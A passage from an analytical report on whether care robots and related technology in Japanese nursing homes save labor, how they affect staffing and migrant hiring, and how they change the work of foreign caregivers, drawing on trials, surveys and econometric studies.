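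Companion robots range from Paro, a mechanical baby seal that responds to stroking, to talking machines that lead exercises. In Wuzhen, residents do gymnastics with a small robot called Xiaobai. The chief executive of a Chinese robotics company told Chen about an old man whose eyes lit up when the company's robot answered him in the Sichuan dialect. Language models have made such conversations much easier to program, but they save labor only if a caregiver would otherwise have done the talking. In the ministry's 2025 survey, 67% of providers with communication robots reported better care and 45% reported a lighter load on staff.

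Chores may be a better target for automation. "Other indirect work" takes up 16% of the day in the Japanese time study, as much as lifting and toileting combined, and a robot can carry a tray or a bag of linen without touching anyone. The Wuzhen home already uses robots to deliver meals. In Japan, though, chores are often done by care assistants, who cost less than trained caregivers. In the ministry's survey, 39% of all providers employed assistants, mostly for cleaning, tidying and changing beds. A delivery robot may therefore cost more than the assistant's time it saves, even if it costs less than a caregiver's time.

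### Humanoid robots in late 2026

As far as published reports show, humanoid robots were not yet doing ordinary care work in the autumn of 2026, and the most advanced work was still in laboratories. Giulia De Togni of the University of Edinburgh describes in Asia Times how a humanoid in a Tokyo laboratory lifted a mannequin from a bed. The engineers had repeated the test hundreds of times over several weeks, "with mixed results". For many of the tests De Togni watched, they had cleared the floor and adjusted the lighting. People partly or wholly controlled some of the robots remotely. At a forum in South Korea in October, Tamon Miyake of Waseda University presented research on humanoids that turn people in bed and dress them.

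Robots look more capable at trade fairs. In *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은*, 서 (2026) reports from one in Tokyo that same month, where a company employee used remote control to make a robot called Ena shake out a T-shirt, fold it, put it in a bag and close the zip. Its maker, Enactic, is training it to clean and sort laundry and says it is still in development. A remotely operated robot saves no labor unless one operator can run several, although it could move the work to where wages are lower.

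Trials in real homes have begun with machines that do narrower tasks. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University told the forum in South Korea about a robot that helps a person eat, which researchers had placed in a home for a month. A month in a home is a much harder test than an exhibition, but this was a research deployment. Another AI device at the Tokyo fair was a sensor worn on the neck during meals. Its software picks out the sound of swallowing, and a specialist uses the recording to adjust the person's food. This could prevent some cases of pneumonia, but it adds to the specialist's work.

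The technology care homes use every day is simpler: sensors, hoists, bathing equipment, records software and, in a few places, wheeled robots that carry things. De Togni expects lifting, mobility and routine monitoring to remain the tasks where machines are most likely to be widely used. Robotics is advancing quickly, so a demonstration from 2026 is weak evidence about what robots will be able to do by 2040. Estimates based on measured time savings apply only to machines that homes can already buy.

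### An estimate of the net labor saving

No one seems to have measured *a* for a whole nursing home, so the following estimate adds up the results of the separate trials. It starts from the eight-hour day in the time study and assumes the home installs speech-to-text software, lifts and night monitoring.

In the trial, speech-to-text software cut record-keeping by 11 minutes, but other indirect work filled that time, so there was no net saving.

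Lifts saved 52% of staff time on toilet trips that had needed two people. Lifting and toileting take 78 minutes a day, but nobody knows how much of that is two-person work. Lifts would save about 10 minutes a day if a quarter of it is (78 × 0.25 × 0.52), and about 20 minutes if half is.

Night monitoring saves 17 minutes of a 600-minute night, or 2.8%. If night shifts account for a fifth of all care hours, that is about 3 minutes of an average eight-hour day. The ministry's figure of 1.27 times as many residents per worker would mean 21% fewer night hours (1 − 1 ÷ 1.27), or about 20 minutes of the average day.

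Running the devices also takes time. The estimate includes an allowance of 4 minutes a day for all three systems, which is about what device work took in the first month of the speech-to-text trial.

| Minutes saved per eight-hour day | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text records | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Lifts | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Night monitoring | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Running the devices | −4 | −4 | −4 |
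| Total | −4 | 20 | 47 |
| Share of 480 minutes | −1% | 4% | 10% |

A plausible range for *a* with current machines is therefore from about zero to 10%, with 4% as a reasonable middle value. The shares of two-person lifts and night work are guesses, and either could move the middle value by a percentage point or two. The trials probably overstate the savings, because the ministry chose homes that were interested in taking part, gave them advice, paid for the new equipment they borrowed, and compared them only with their own past results. Eggleston and colleagues also cite a research review which found that care robots had not yet reduced nurses' workload as promised.

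A saving of 4% would reduce Japan's projected need for care workers in 2040 by about 109,000, or roughly a fifth of the gap of 570,000. The ministry's goal of a 20% gain in efficiency is twice the high estimate, and to reach it, homes would need machines that do much more than those in the trials. For example, a robot that reliably took over half of the other indirect work would save 39 minutes a day, or 8%.

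These figures apply to nursing homes, where several caregivers share the work. A hoist may well protect a live-in caregiver's back, but it can't free a second caregiver because she works alone. A bed sensor may let her sleep through the night, but the family will still need her in the house.

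## Staffing and migrant hiring in nursing homes that adopted robots

In the main study of staffing, Eggleston and colleagues found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more caregivers, and that the additional ones were all non-regular workers, meaning people on part-time, temporary or other flexible contracts. Staffing was higher even though, if machines save about 4% of care hours, a home with 42 caregivers could in principle manage with one or two fewer. A later study, which used a lottery for robot subsidies, found a small fall in staff. Only Eggleston and colleagues tested whether robots change the hiring of migrants, and their estimate is too imprecise to rule out much.

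### Which homes buy robots

Of the 857 homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied, 223 had at least one robot in 2017. The homes with robots employed 47.7 care workers on average, 18% more than the 40.4 in homes without robots. They also had more residents with severe needs, and were more likely to have a human resources manager (68% versus 58%) and to be raising wages to keep staff (59% versus 45%). Any of these differences could explain some of the gap in staffing.

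Tosaka, Funada and Goto found much the same pattern in a larger sample of 4,688 residential care providers, pooled from three years of the same national survey. Providers that used other information technology had about three times the odds of having a care robot. If 15% of providers without such technology had robots, for example, three times the odds would mean that about 35% of those with it did. Each additional employee raised the odds by 0.8%, so 100 more employees would more than double them. Having a supervisor for employment management raised the odds by 61%.

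Homes with younger care workers were also more likely to have robots. An average age ten years higher went with about 40% lower odds of having them. Young staff may adapt to new devices more easily, or the devices may attract young staff. Recruiting young people from abroad would also make a home's workforce younger, so this result could partly reflect migrant hiring. Tosaka and colleagues aimed to describe which providers adopt robots, and their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

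### Subsidies as an instrument

Statistical controls can't account for differences that nobody recorded, such as how good a home's manager is. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used the prefectures' robot subsidies as an instrumental variable. They divided the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidize in 2017 by the number of nursing homes there. This ratio averaged 0.21 and ranged from zero to 1.16. For each additional planned robot per home, a home was about 43 percentage points more likely to have a robot. The method works only if the subsidies affect staffing solely through robots.

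### More staff on flexible contracts

The study reports its results in log points, which are differences between natural logarithms. Small differences in log points are nearly the same as percentages, so 0.043 log points is about 4%, but large ones need to be converted by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the estimate and subtracting one. For example, 0.278 log points is about 32%.

| Effect of having a robot on the number of | Ordinary estimate | As a percentage | Instrumented estimate | As a percentage |
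|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 0.043 | 4% | 0.278 | 32% |
| Nurses | 0.068 | 7% | 0.388 | 47% |
| All staff | 0.058 | 6% | 0.255 | 29% |
| Regular care workers | 0.031 | 3% | −0.078 | −8% |
| Non-regular care workers | 0.080 | 8% | 1.062 | 189% |
| Regular nurses | 0.068 | 7% | −0.001 | 0% |
| Non-regular nurses | 0.041 | 4% | 0.784 | 119% |

The ordinary estimates compare homes with and without robots after controlling for recorded differences. Only the estimate for nurses as a whole is clearly different from zero. The instrumented estimates are far larger. In these, all of the growth is among non-regular staff, while the estimates for regular staff are close to zero or slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

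Eggleston and colleagues read the log points as percentages and therefore report 28% more care workers, a figure repeated in Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage*. The error is small for care workers overall but large for non-regular care workers. An increase of 1.062 log points means their number nearly triples, from an average of about 12 per home to about 35, but Eggleston and colleagues write that it "approximately doubles".

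Even this conversion may be inaccurate. The average home had only about 2.5 non-regular nurses, so some homes presumably had none, and zero has no logarithm. Yet the results for non-regular nurses include all 857 homes. If the researchers added one to every count, a common solution, their estimates don't convert neatly into percentages. They don't explain how they handled any zeros.

Staffing rules alone do not explain the absence of job losses. Long-stay homes in the sample had one care worker or nurse for every 1.2 residents, far more than the legal minimum of one for every three. Most could have legally cut staff if robots had made that attractive.

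### Keeping staff

About a third of managers said that keeping staff was a problem. In the instrumented estimate, having a robot made them 26 percentage points less likely to say so, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2 points to a fall of 50. Without the instrument, the estimated fall is less than 2 points and indistinguishable from zero.

A manager's opinion of retention is also weaker evidence than a count of departures. The working paper by Eggleston and colleagues includes such counts. In its instrumented estimates, robot adoption lowered the rate at which care workers left by 4.3 percentage points, compared with a typical rate of about 15%. The standard error (a measure of how much an estimate could vary by chance) is 7.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or even an increase. For regular workers, the estimated effect on departures is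 practically zero.

The same figures give reason to doubt the growth in staff. Prefectures began subsidizing robots in 2015, so if the subsidized robots led homes to expand their care staff by a third, the expansion happened within about two years. Homes growing that fast should have hired many more people than they lost. But the estimated effect is a 4.6-point fall in hiring, almost the same as the fall in departures, which implies no extra growth in the workforce. These estimates don't support the headline result, but they are too imprecise to refute it, and some homes may have finished expanding before the period the figures cover.

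### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

A few bed sensors and hoists seem unlikely to make a nursing home take on a third more caregivers. The increase may partly reflect the survey's counting of people rather than hours. A home that replaces a full-time caregiver with two half-time ones has one more employee but provides the same amount of care. If average working time fell by 24%, say from 36 hours a week to about 27, a home with 32% more care workers would get no additional hours. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed. They also suggest that nurses in homes with robots may work fewer night hours, which would help explain their lower estimated monthly pay.

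Homes with robots also had no obvious source of money for thirteen additional care workers. If each worked 20 hours a week at the 2017 average of ¥965 an hour, they would cost a home about ¥13 million a year. The subsidies typically covered no more than ¥100,000 per robot. Revenue grew no faster in homes with robots, which is unsurprising because most homes were nearly full and the government sets their prices. The instrumented estimate is 4.4 percentage points slower growth, with a standard error of 3.9. Most likely the new part-timers did work that other staff had done before, or the true increase was much smaller than 32%.

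The result also depends on which characteristics the researchers hold constant:

| What the estimate controls for | Care workers | Regular care workers | Non-regular care workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.469 | −0.520 | −0.211 |
| Traits of the prefecture | −0.112 | −0.291 | 0.574 |
| The same, plus fixed traits of the home | −0.045 | −0.491 | 0.938 |
| The same, plus numbers of residents by level of need | 0.284 | −0.192 | 1.419 |
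| All controls | 0.278 | −0.078 | 1.062 |

The overall increase in care workers appears only in the last two rows, where the researchers control for the number of residents. This control is reasonable because a home with 90 residents needs more staff than one with 60, and robots are unlikely to have changed the size of many homes within two years. But it means the study found more staff for a given number of residents, not that homes with robots grew. The shift towards non-regular workers is more robust, appearing in every row except the one with no controls, which is too imprecise to show anything.

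Eggleston and colleagues suggest that the instrumented estimates are much larger than the ordinary ones because homes that struggle to hire may be the ones that turn to robots. An ordinary comparison would then understate how much robots increase staffing, and the instrument would correct for this. That is plausible, but an instrument can also magnify small errors. The published figures imply that one more planned robot per home was associated with 0.119 log points more care workers and a 0.428 higher probability of having a robot. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.278. If something else about the prefectures with larger plans raised staffing by 5% for each additional planned robot per home, that alone would appear in the estimate as an increase of about 12% due to robots.

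At least two other factors could explain a link between robot subsidies and higher staffing. The first is other spending on care. Robot subsidies came out of a larger fund that prefectures could also use to recruit workers and improve buildings. The researchers rightly control for both kinds of spending, because both are correlated with robot adoption, but this doesn't account for differences in how well the prefectures spent the money. The second is the ambition of the homes themselves. Municipalities draw up their subsidy plans by asking homes whether they intend to adopt robots, so an area with many homes planning to modernize and recruit could end up with both a large subsidy plan and more staff.

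The researchers checked whether labor markets and demography predicted which prefectures offered subsidies, and found that they did not. But with 20 characteristics and only 47 prefectures, such a test can easily miss real differences, and it includes no measure of how ambitious the homes were. The main results also rest on few independent comparisons, because the instrument has at most 47 different values and the analysis controls for 17 prefecture characteristics. The true uncertainty is therefore probably greater than the published standard errors suggest.

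Eggleston and colleagues estimated the effect of each type of robot separately, but the results cannot be taken at face value. They imply that monitoring and communication robots would multiply the number of non-regular care workers by 4.7, and that transfer aids would multiply it by 19, from 12 people to more than 220. Each calculation attributes the whole effect of the subsidies to a single type of robot, and because few homes had transfer aids, it attributes a great many workers to each one. The estimates are not useful for judging transfer aids, but they show how easily the method can turn a modest difference between prefectures into a very large effect.

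Using the subsidy plans for 2016 instead of 2017 gives similar results, as does leaving out homes for short-term rehabilitation. The researchers couldn't repeat the analysis for 2018 because so many prefectures had introduced subsidies by then that the differences between them no longer predicted adoption well enough. The survey covers different homes each year and the staffing estimates come from 2017 alone, so the study didn't compare "staffing trends", although Stanford University's article says it did and that the comparison could "confidently isolate the technology’s causal effects".

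### A lottery for robot subsidies

In 2021, one metropolitan prefecture in Japan used a lottery to choose which care facilities could receive a robot subsidy, and this random selection makes the robots' effects easier to study. The preprint *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care* covers 200 residential facilities from 2020 to 2023, including 72 that won the lottery and 128 that lost. The two groups had similar staffing before the lottery.

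In the first year, the winners' care workforce shrank by 1.11 people relative to the losers' (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 2.20). The gap narrowed in 2022 and 2023. The share of part-time staff also fell somewhat more at the winning facilities, the opposite of what Eggleston and colleagues found. Weekly hours rose slightly more at the winning facilities, so total staff hours may have fallen by less than the headcount, or not at all. Night staffing stayed the same among the winners and rose a little among the losers.

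This is weak evidence that robots replace caregivers. The interval barely excludes zero, and the researchers compared at least four outcomes in each of three years. If robots had no effect and the 12 comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one appearing significant. The first year also fell during the pandemic, when staffing was unusual, although that affected both winners and losers.

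The lottery is stronger evidence against a large increase in staff. It compares facilities that could get a subsidy with facilities that could not. Some losers may have bought robots anyway and some winners may not have bought any, so the effect of having a robot could be larger than the difference between the groups. But even if winning raised the share of facilities with new robots by only 25 percentage points, and each of those additional facilities hired 13 more care workers, the winners would have gained about three workers on average relative to the losers, whereas they lost one.

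The two studies cover different years, and the lottery covers only one prefecture, whose facilities may be smaller than the nursing homes in the national survey. Even so, the lottery probably deserves more weight on the total number of staff, because a facility's plans or ambitions could not affect whether it won. Together, the studies suggest that the kinds of robots on sale from 2017 to 2021 changed the number of caregivers in a home by a few percent at most, but it is still unclear whether the number rose or fell.

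### Homes surveyed twice

Three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), surveyed nursing homes themselves in early 2020 and again in 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. They asked how many robots each home had and what tasks the robots performed. This improves on the 2017 survey data, which count a home with one bed sensor the same as a home with fifty.

A summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that nursing homes had 7.7 monitoring robots on average in 2020, and that doubling the number was associated with a 3% increase in caregiving staff, or about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. A 10% increase in robots of all kinds was associated with a 0.24% increase in employees. The association was again strongest for non-regular workers, and fewer employees left as homes added robots.

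These effects are much easier to believe than a 32% increase, but they are correlations. Surveying the same homes twice lets researchers control for anything about a home that stays the same, such as its location or a manager who is good in both years, but not for things that change. A home that opens a new wing will buy sensors for the new beds and hire staff to care for their residents, and in the data it will look as if the sensors created the jobs. Lee and colleagues found that homes with more monitoring and transfer robots also had more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists. This could be because growing homes buy robots or because robots help homes grow, as in the productivity effect, and the surveys can't distinguish the two.

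The results on quality of care are mixed. Homes that added robots, especially monitoring robots, had fewer pressure ulcers (sores from lying too long in one position) and used restraints less often. Staff may have turned residents more promptly, or better homes may have been improving in several ways at once. Mobility robots were associated with more falls. The summary for the Cato Institute suggests that problems can arise when frail residents use new technology to move about more. Some additional falls may be acceptable if residents can walk to the dining room, but treating an injured resident also takes up caregivers' time.

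### Evidence from outside Japan

There seems to be no comparable study of robots and staffing in another country, mainly because few homes elsewhere have enough robots to study. Eggleston and colleagues describe the use of robots in most care settings outside Japan as exploratory.

Researchers in other countries have mostly asked different questions. *Adoption and Needs of Smart Care Technologies in Long-Term Care Facilities*, a national survey in Taiwan, found that nearly half of care facilities had adopted smart care technology or planned to within a year. Small facilities worried more about the cost, which fits the Japanese finding that large providers are more likely to have robots. *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* reports interviews with nursing assistants at five facilities in Sichuan, China. Most had little or no experience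 with care robots, so their worries were about working alongside them in the future.

*Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* examines how night monitoring and automatic medicine dispensing relate to the time staff spend on direct care and medication. Most of the medicine technology these units relied on was in pharmacies, where machines packed each resident's pills, so nurses only had to hand them out. Some of the work had therefore moved to the pharmacies. Counting only care home staff would show a saving of labor even if the pharmacies had hired people to run the machines.

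### Do homes with robots hire fewer migrants?

In 2017, 20.8% of Japanese nursing homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14.3% of homes without robots. Homes with robots were also more likely to plan to hire foreign workers (40.5% compared with 29.7%). After controls, the difference in the share employing foreign workers was 6.3 percentage points, and it was largest for homes with transfer aids.

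As in the comparison of countries, a staff shortage can lead a home both to buy a hoist and to recruit in Vietnam, even if each reduces the need for the other. Doing both therefore doesn't make robots and migrant caregivers complements.

The instrument should in principle separate the effect of the robots from the effect of the shortage. It gives an estimate of 3.8 percentage points less migrant hiring, with a standard error of 13.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −30 to +22 points. Because only about 16% of the homes employed any foreign workers, the data are compatible with robots either ending migrant hiring in the homes that adopted them or more than doubling it. The estimate for plans to hire is just as imprecise, at −2.9 points with a standard error of 13.0.

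The ordinary estimate of 6.3 points lies comfortably inside the instrumented estimate's confidence interval, so the instrumented result neither confirms nor contradicts it. Eggleston and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the association between robots and migrant hiring "does not appear to be causal". A study with this standard error would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect were at least about 37 points. Detecting an effect of 6.3 points with the same probability would take roughly 35 times as much data, or about 30,000 homes, and Japan had only about 12,200 homes of these types in 2017.

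Even a more precise estimate would not show how many foreign workers homes employed, because the survey recorded only whether they employed any. A home that went from ten foreign caregivers to two would show no change, and one that hired its first would count the same as one that went from none to twenty.

If the increase in non-regular staff is real, it could matter more for migrants than the result of the direct test. The survey's records of individual workers cover age, sex, qualifications and type of contract, but apparently not nationality. If the new part-timers were mostly local people who could manage the job once a machine did some of the lifting, *N* in the formula for residual demand would rise and homes would need fewer migrants. If many of them were foreign students or the spouses of foreign workers, the increase would mean more work for migrants.

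The date of the survey is another limitation. In 2017, homes could recruit caregivers under trade agreements with countries such as Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, but the Specified Skilled Worker visa did not begin until 2019. Many homes that wanted migrants probably couldn't get them. Robots could have greatly reduced or increased that unmet demand without changing the number of migrants hired. Now that migrant caregivers are easier to recruit, the effect of robots on hiring could be quite different.

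Repeating the lottery study with counts of foreign staff would be the most promising way to find out. Researchers would need to know how many foreign caregivers each winning and losing facility employed before and after the draw, and how many hours they worked. They would also need more than 200 facilities, because the lottery study was only just large enough to detect a change of one worker in the whole care staff, of which foreign caregivers are a small part.

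## How machines change the work migrant caregivers do

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home while it tried out three robots. The robots gave caregivers more to do, raised costs and took some of the skill out of the work. In *Robots vs migrants?*, Wright (2019) concluded that such machines were unlikely to replace caregivers in the foreseeable future, but might make it easier to employ migrants, though in worse jobs. He disputes the common assumption that Japan must choose between machines and foreign staff.

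### One home and three robots

The home, which Wright calls Sakura, had 37 care staff, about half of them temporary or part-time, and 80 residents with an average age of 89. A machine called Hug lifted residents, the robot seal Paro kept them company, and Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, helped with recreation.

Staff had to clean, store, update and move each robot. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation with the anthropologist Jason Danely, Wright explains that these chores displaced talking with residents and getting to know them, which he regards as the skilled part of the job. A column in the Taipei Times (2026) describes Pepper leading an exercise class at another Japanese facility while a human handler did the same movements beside it. The robot saved no labor in that class because the handler had to be there throughout.

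Although more than 80% of Sakura's caregivers had back pain, they rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one thought the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage". According to Anne Allison's review of Wright's 2023 book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the trials lasted six weeks, and the director then decided that none of the robots had saved enough work. The home kept none of them, but its staff already used iPads for their records, and it later bought robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to do the floors.

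Watching one home can show how a robot creates work, including small chores that no survey would ask about, but not how often this happens. Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several other homes that had bought care robots, and found that people had largely stopped using the robots within a few months. Still, six weeks is a short trial, and the extra work of learning a new device can fade, as it did in the health ministry's speech-to-text trial.

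The choice of robots matters even more. Sakura tried a transfer aid and two communication robots, the kinds that Japanese buyers most often abandon. If it had tried bed sensors, which buyers rarely abandon, Wright might well have written a less critical book. For *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (2021), Vogt and König visited four other homes in 2019 and found staff similarly reluctant to use robots. They argue that software saved more time than robots did, mainly on documentation.

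### Care that needs less Japanese

Wright's argument about migrants depends on the idea that robots can make care "culturally odorless". The media scholar Koichi Iwabuchi used this term for Japanese exports, such as the Walkman, that carry little trace of Japan.

Sakura held frequent karaoke sessions and weekly music therapy, and Japanese caregivers told Wright that foreign colleagues could not be properly accepted because they didn't know the traditional songs. If a robot led the songs and exercises, the caregiver working beside it might not need to know the songs or much Japanese. The remaining work would be mostly fetching, cleaning and keeping watch, which a home can teach quickly, so it could hire migrants with less training. Wright expects their jobs to be less secure and have lower standing, because many more people could do the work.

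This is a prediction, since Sakura gave up the robots and Wright could not observe it hiring migrants to work alongside them. But something close to his scenario exists at a nursing home in Otsuki, west of Tokyo, where 11 of the 35 care workers are foreign. The home took part in NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting's *外国人介護人材の受入れ・定着にむけた効果的な ICT 機器等のツールの利用に関する調査研究事業報告書* (2025), a study of the technology foreign caregivers use, conducted for the health ministry. The home has a machine that runs karaoke and exercise sessions. Its manager said that foreign staff find it hard to plan and lead such sessions themselves, but do it without trouble once someone has shown them the steps.

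A machine can stand in for cultural knowledge, and it doesn't need to be humanoid. It is less clear whether this makes the job worse. The manager said that staff could concentrate on the residents because the machine ran the program, whereas Wright saw distance between them at Sakura. But the interviewers at this home spoke only to managers and a Japanese caregiver, and the foreign staff might have described it differently.

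Evidence on insecure jobs is also mixed. Eggleston and colleagues found growth in non-regular staff, which fits Wright's argument, but the result of the subsidy lottery does not fit it.

### What experienced migrants know

Ikeuchi (2023), in *高齢化のなかケアの枯渇とどう向き合うか*, looks at Filipino caregivers and care robots side by side. Ikeuchi interviewed 25 Filipino migrants, 20 of whom had worked in care. Many of the older women had come to Japan from the 1980s onwards to work in bars, married Japanese men and moved into care in middle age. They had become very good at emotional labor, the work of managing other people's feelings as part of a job. One of them, aged 61, suggests a honeymoon to the old men she helps on the toilet, and they laugh. A 35-year-old woman on a Specified Skilled Worker visa, who had been in care for four months, did not know what to say when a resident who had just been to the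 toilet insisted on going again.

Ikeuchi expects this kind of skill to become rarer as workers on visas lasting a few years replace women who settled for life. The younger woman also has 13 fewer years of experience in care, so she may become just as good if she stays. But Ikeuchi argues that few people on her kind of visa will stay that long, because permission to settle depends on a difficult national examination for care workers. The examination tests textbook Japanese, which also holds back the older women, who speak fluently but often read and write poorly.

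Care work could therefore become less skilled even without robots. Neither Wright nor Ikeuchi compared migrants on the same visa in homes with and without machines, which would be necessary to find out how much machines contribute to the loss of skill. The pandemic prevented Ikeuchi from working in a care home as planned, so the interviews with migrants and the visits to robot laboratories are separate pieces of research.

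In Ikeuchi's view, recruiting short-term migrants and buying robots both treat care as a quantity to supply at the lowest cost. The main example is Zenkoukai, a care provider in Tokyo that tested more than 130 devices in three years and kept 20. Between 2015 and 2021, it went from one care worker for every 1.86 residents to one for every 2.82, or about a third fewer staff per resident. This is far more than the saving supported by the ministry's trials, which was 10% at most.

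The figures come from Zenkoukai, though, and there is no similar home without the devices to compare it with. Zenkoukai began with slightly more staff than the national average of one for every two residents, so it could have made some cuts without any machines. A staffing ratio also doesn't show whether residents still get the same care. Zenkoukai's software uses icons and dictation to suit its aging workforce. Ikeuchi, citing Wright, points out that these features also suit foreigners who read little Japanese.

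### Keeping records in a second language

Many foreign caregivers can talk to residents long before they can write about them. At Shukoen, a nursing home in western Japan, they used to be kept off the night shift because they couldn't manage the records. Shukoen was short of night staff, and the migrants, most of whom were sending money home, lost the extra pay. Shukoen helped a software company develop a multilingual record system, which it introduced in 2020, and its foreign caregivers now work nights.

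They still do so alongside a Japanese colleague, because in an emergency they may panic and fail to describe the situation accurately. The translation also covers only menus and some other items, which appear in 14 languages, while anything a colleague types about a resident stays in Japanese. A caregiver from Myanmar told NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting that the Burmese version had been useful at first, but that they had since switched to Japanese.

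The same study surveyed 119 foreign caregivers at five employers around the end of 2024. It grouped them by their level on the standard Japanese proficiency test, from N5 (beginner) to N1 (most advanced). The table covers the 114 whose level the study reports.

| Level of Japanese | People | Dictate records | Have used a translation device or app | Have used e-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1–N2 (high) | 41 | 15% | 61% | 39% |
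| N3 (middle) | 53 | 9% | 68% | 47% |
| N4–N5 (low) | 20 | 5% | 80% | 25% |

Translation mostly reaches the people who need it, but dictation may not. Only 12 of the 119 caregivers dictated their records, and just one of them was in the lowest group. With such small numbers this could be chance, but the caregivers' comments suggest a reason. If they mispronounce a word, the software writes a different one, and they may not know the characters well enough to notice.

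There seem to be no published error rates for foreign caregivers dictating in Japanese. Suppose the software gets one word in 50 wrong for a native speaker and one in ten wrong for someone with a strong accent. About two-thirds of the native speaker's 20-word notes would contain no mistakes, compared with only about one in eight of the other speaker's. The foreign caregiver would have to make more corrections, and make them in the language she has most trouble reading.

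AI that drafts whole reports avoids part of this problem because it starts from records already in the system. Washinmura's *Allm's AI Summary Feature Cuts Visiting Nursing Documentation Time* (2026) describes a test in which 15 visiting nurses used such a tool 460 times between August and October 2025. It cut the time they spent on reports by up to 42%, which is the vendor's best result, not an average. Checking a fluent draft also takes much longer for someone who reads Japanese slowly. The manager of another home in NTT Data's study thought AI could also rewrite foreign caregivers' notes in clearer Japanese. That would make the notes easier for colleagues to use, as long as the rewriting didn't change the caregiver's meaning.

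Handheld translators are less useful to foreign caregivers than their popularity with employers suggests. A nursing home in Osaka found that staff could not use them while changing diapers or bathing residents, and it stopped using them after about six months, as its foreign staff learned Japanese. When the government subsidized tools for foreign caregivers, 15 of the 20 employers that answered a survey chose translators. Many of these employers had only recently begun hiring from abroad, according to the health ministry, so the devices may have been useful for the first few months.

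Several managers worried that such tools would stop foreign staff from learning Japanese. The manager of a home in Aomori, in northern Japan, pointed out that caregivers can fill in records by choosing from menus and copying earlier entries, but also said that after two or three years foreign staff wrote as well as their Japanese colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured how the tools affect foreign caregivers' chances of passing the national examination. Shukoen reports that nearly all of its foreign caregivers pass, but most of them studied at a vocational college first.

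### Easier to hire and easier to replace

Employers in NTT Data's study mostly saw technology as a way to attract and keep foreign staff. The Otsuki home's operator shows applicants abroad videos of its devices, and the home's manager said that rural homes without such attractions struggle to recruit. Another manager said that technology alone doesn't make people stay. These are the opinions of employers whom the researchers chose for their advanced use of technology, and the researchers didn't compare hiring at these homes with hiring elsewhere.

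If a job becomes easier to learn, the people already doing it lose some bargaining power. Suppose a home spends ¥600,000 on training and supervision before a newcomer can replace an experienced caregiver. The home should be willing to pay up to about that much to keep her. If multilingual software and lifts reduce the cost to ¥200,000, it should be willing to pay only a third as much. But the same tools also make it easier for her to start work at another home, if her visa allows it. The Otsuki manager complained that staff move to Tokyo once they have learned the job, which suggests that some foreign caregivers already have a fair amount of bargaining power.

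GAATW objects to policies that treat migrant care as low-skilled, temporary labor and leave the workers disposable. It wants governments to recognize the work as skilled, with fair pay and proper training. By that standard, Shukoen's software is probably an improvement because it gave foreign caregivers access to better-paid shifts, but software that an employer used as a reason not to train them would not be. Ikeuchi reports that the president of a Japanese care workers' union raised a related objection in 2022, telling a government committee that care homes are not factories.

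Some migrants gain skills from the technology. At a rehabilitation home in Nara, one of the two staff members who lead the use of new devices is a foreign caregiver. The manager sees this role as a route to promotion for people who would find it hard to become managers through care work alone. At a home care office in Akashi, near Kobe, all ten caregivers are foreign, and they rely on smartphones, group chat and AI-written meeting minutes. According to the health ministry, all ten hold the visa for nationally certified care workers, so in that office the technology supports highly trained migrants rather than replacing training.

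The Aomori home installed ceiling hoists in 2013 after an Indonesian caregiver said she could not move a resident who weighed 100 kilograms. Its manager says the hoists have prevented back injuries and accidents. In the survey, 42% of the foreign caregivers named lifting or mobility aids among the three devices they would most like to use, as did 60% of those with the weakest Japanese. Sakura's staff rejected Hug because they valued lifting by hand, but a small caregiver who has to move a heavy resident may prefer a machine.

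### Cameras

Foreign caregivers may have more to gain from cameras than their Japanese colleagues, because they find it harder to explain themselves. Asked in the survey which device they would want when reporting an accident to a supervisor, 36% chose a monitoring camera, the most common answer. Some said they couldn't always put what had happened into words. At a rehabilitation home in Osaka, Japanese staff question foreign colleagues after an accident to fill the gaps in their written reports, which go to the authorities and the family and can affect who has to pay compensation. A recording could help show whether the caregiver was at fault.

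These answers probably understate any unease about cameras, because employers passed the questionnaire to their staff and it asked respondents where they worked. Ikeuchi heard a leading robotics engineer tell an audience that "monitoring" was a polite word for surveillance. Ikeuchi adds that the data that care homes send to a national database let companies and the government see the work of staff as well as the health of residents.

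In home care, where a caregiver is alone with the client, employers disagree about cameras. The Akashi company has put them in the homes of about ten of its 60 clients, mainly to replace some night visits. It says the cameras also help against harassment, which foreign staff hesitate to report for fear of losing their jobs. Staff look at the pictures only when they need to, and the system saves an image each time they do. A company in Kyoto is reluctant to use cameras because it believes in trusting its caregivers. A third company, in Tokyo, thinks cameras would put pressure on staff but could protect them when a client with dementia accuses them of theft. It has not installed any. Some of its clients' families have installed their own, but the company can't see those recordings and so can't use them to defend a caregiver.

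## What happens to care and to automation when migrant labor becomes scarcer or more plentiful

Changes in immigration offer another way to find out whether machines can substitute for migrant caregivers. If machines can do most of what these caregivers do, a care provider that loses its migrant workers can buy machines, and the people it looks after should hardly notice. Otherwise, those people will get less care or worse care. This evidence matters because the only direct test, in Japanese nursing homes, was too imprecise to settle much.

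Most of the evidence on care comes from the United States. Older people there got less help when immigrants left, and probably got somewhat better care when more arrived. Farms and factories largely responded to changes in immigration as if machines and migrants were substitutes.

### More immigrants, slightly more care

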